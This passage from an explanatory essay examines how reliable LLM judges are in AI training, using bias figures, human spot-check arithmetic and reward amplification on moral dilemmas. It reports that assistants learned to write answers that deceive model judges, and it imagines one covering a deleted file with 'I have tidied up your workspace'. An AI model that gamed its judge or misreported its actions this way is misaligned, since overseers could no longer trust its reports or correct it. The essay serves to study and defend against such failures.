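Criteria have less effect when the judge only reads them before giving an overall verdict. In Soumik's tests on MT-Bench, a list of five criteria changed agreement with people by between −1.0 and +2.2 percentage points. Combining the criteria with step-by-step reasoning and verdicts in both answer orders raised agreement more, from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the same combination slightly increased Claude's preference for formatting, from 0.68 to 0.73, so a judge can agree with people more often and still be just as easy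 to exploit.

**Human checks.** Reviewers can catch more of a judge's errors if they check a random sample of the verdicts that stay the same when the order is reversed, as well as those that change. Suppose a judge compares 10,000 pairs of responses in both orders and changes its preference in 1,000 of them. If people review only those 1,000, and a confident tone misleads the judge in 5% of the other 9,000, then 450 wrong labels will enter the training data unreviewed, all favoring confident responses. A random sample of 300 from the 9,000 would contain about 15 of these errors, probably enough for a reviewer to notice that the wrongly preferred responses all sound confident.

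Human reviewers may also be unable to settle the split cases, since judges tend to change their verdicts where people have little preference. Reviewers should therefore be able to record a tie, because otherwise their labels may be almost as random as the judge's.

Developers can train a judge to ignore irrelevant features. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained one partly on comparisons in which they had changed the order, length or format of the answers. Its agreement with human labels on one test rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. This training is promising for known biases, but developers can't use it against a bias they haven't thought to include.

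None of these measures shows how a judge will perform once an assistant is learning from it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained smaller judges to imitate a stronger one and then trained assistants on their scores. Judges that didn't reason before scoring agreed with the stronger judge nearly as often as those that did. But assistants trained by the non-reasoning judges soon earned rising scores from their own judge and falling scores from the stronger one. Giving the non-reasoning judges criteria written by the stronger judge didn't solve the problem.

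The assistants trained by reasoning judges scored well with the stronger judge by learning to write answers that deceived it and other model judges. A second model judge may be fooled in the same way as the first, so people have to read the assistant's answers at intervals during training.

### Judging compliance with a stated rule

The acceptable amount of instability depends on what the judge has to decide. For example, a rule might require an assistant to tell the user if it has deleted a file without being asked. A person with the full record can check whether the assistant broke this rule, so a developer can measure the judge's error rate against human reviewers.

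Suppose the judge misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 3% of the sessions in which the assistant followed the rule. Assistant X breaks the rule in 2% of sessions and assistant Y in 4%. The judge will flag 4.7% of X's sessions and 6.5% of Y's. Both figures are too high, but the ranking is right, and the gap shrinks only from 2 points to 1.7. The judge is therefore good enough to compare the two assistants, but 62% of the sessions it flags for X are false alarms, so a flag is not enough to conclude that X broke the rule in a particular session.

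Now suppose Y describes its work in an assured tone, which leads the judge to miss half of Y's violations and wrongly flag only 1% of its other sessions. The judge will then flag 3.0% of Y's sessions, so Y will look like the safer assistant even though it is the worse one. The ranking was correct when the judge's error rates were the same for both assistants, but it reversed here because the errors depended on Y's style. The developer can correct this as a survey researcher would, by having people review a random sample of each assistant's sessions.

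Random errors in 10 to 20% of judgments are probably acceptable when training on a rule like this, if the programming experiments are a fair guide. But even a much rarer error can be unacceptable if the assistant can learn to cause it. For example, if the judge accepts "I have tidied up your workspace" as telling the user about a deleted file, the assistant may learn to use that phrase whenever it deletes a file.

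Applying a written principle can still require moral judgment. One principle that Bai and colleagues used is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Two careful readers can agree on every fact in a conversation and still apply this principle differently. When readers can disagree in this way, the judge is deciding an open moral question, even though it appears to be applying a rule.

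### Judging an open dilemma

Suppose a user asks whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair. One answer recommends telling her, another recommends speaking to the husband first, and both are thoughtful. If the judge's preference changes with the order of the answers, that may do no harm. Recording the result as a tie avoids steering the assistant towards either view, which is appropriate if both are reasonable.

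A small but steady preference is more dangerous, because training can magnify it. Developers often train an assistant to maximise its average score minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If β is the weight of the penalty and Δ is the difference in score between two answers, training that fully achieves this goal multiplies the original odds of giving the favoured answer over the other by exp(Δ / β).

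Suppose the judge prefers "tell her" 55% of the time. Under the reward model's formula, the score difference is log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20. With a β of 0.05, the odds that the assistant recommends telling the friend rise by a factor of exp(0.20 / 0.05) = exp(4), or about 55. If it recommended this half the time before training, it would do so 98% of the time afterward. Real training may stop well short of this, but the strict judges' effect on former-state capitals shows that a judge's tendency can become a near-universal rule in the model.

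A judge of open dilemmas can therefore flip often, provided the developer records the flips as ties, but it should have almost no consistent preference for one side. To test for this, a developer can collect dilemmas in which human reviewers accept both verdicts, write an equally good answer for each side, and have the judge compare them in both orders. Over many dilemmas, neither side should win much more than half of the time. The developer should report the win rates separately for each kind of dilemma, because a preference for loyalty to friends and a preference for reporting colleagues could cancel out in the total.

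A safer approach is to reward only the parts of an answer that people can check. A judge can decide whether an answer invented facts, considered the friend's interests as well as the user's, or recommended something its own reasons didn't support. The tournament rewarded the general quality of arguments, and the model learned to sound decisive. Narrower questions leave less room for tone to influence the judge, but the developer still has to test whether it does.

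This approach lets the developer decide whether the assistant should recommend one side. If the judge's preferences determine this, the assistant will acquire a moral position that nobody chose. When a developer uses the judge only for testing, it is better to report results for open dilemmas separately from rule violations, along with the share of comparisons in which the judge changed its preference. A single "ethics score" would count a defensible opinion about a friend's marriage as the same kind of failure as breaking a rule by deleting a file.
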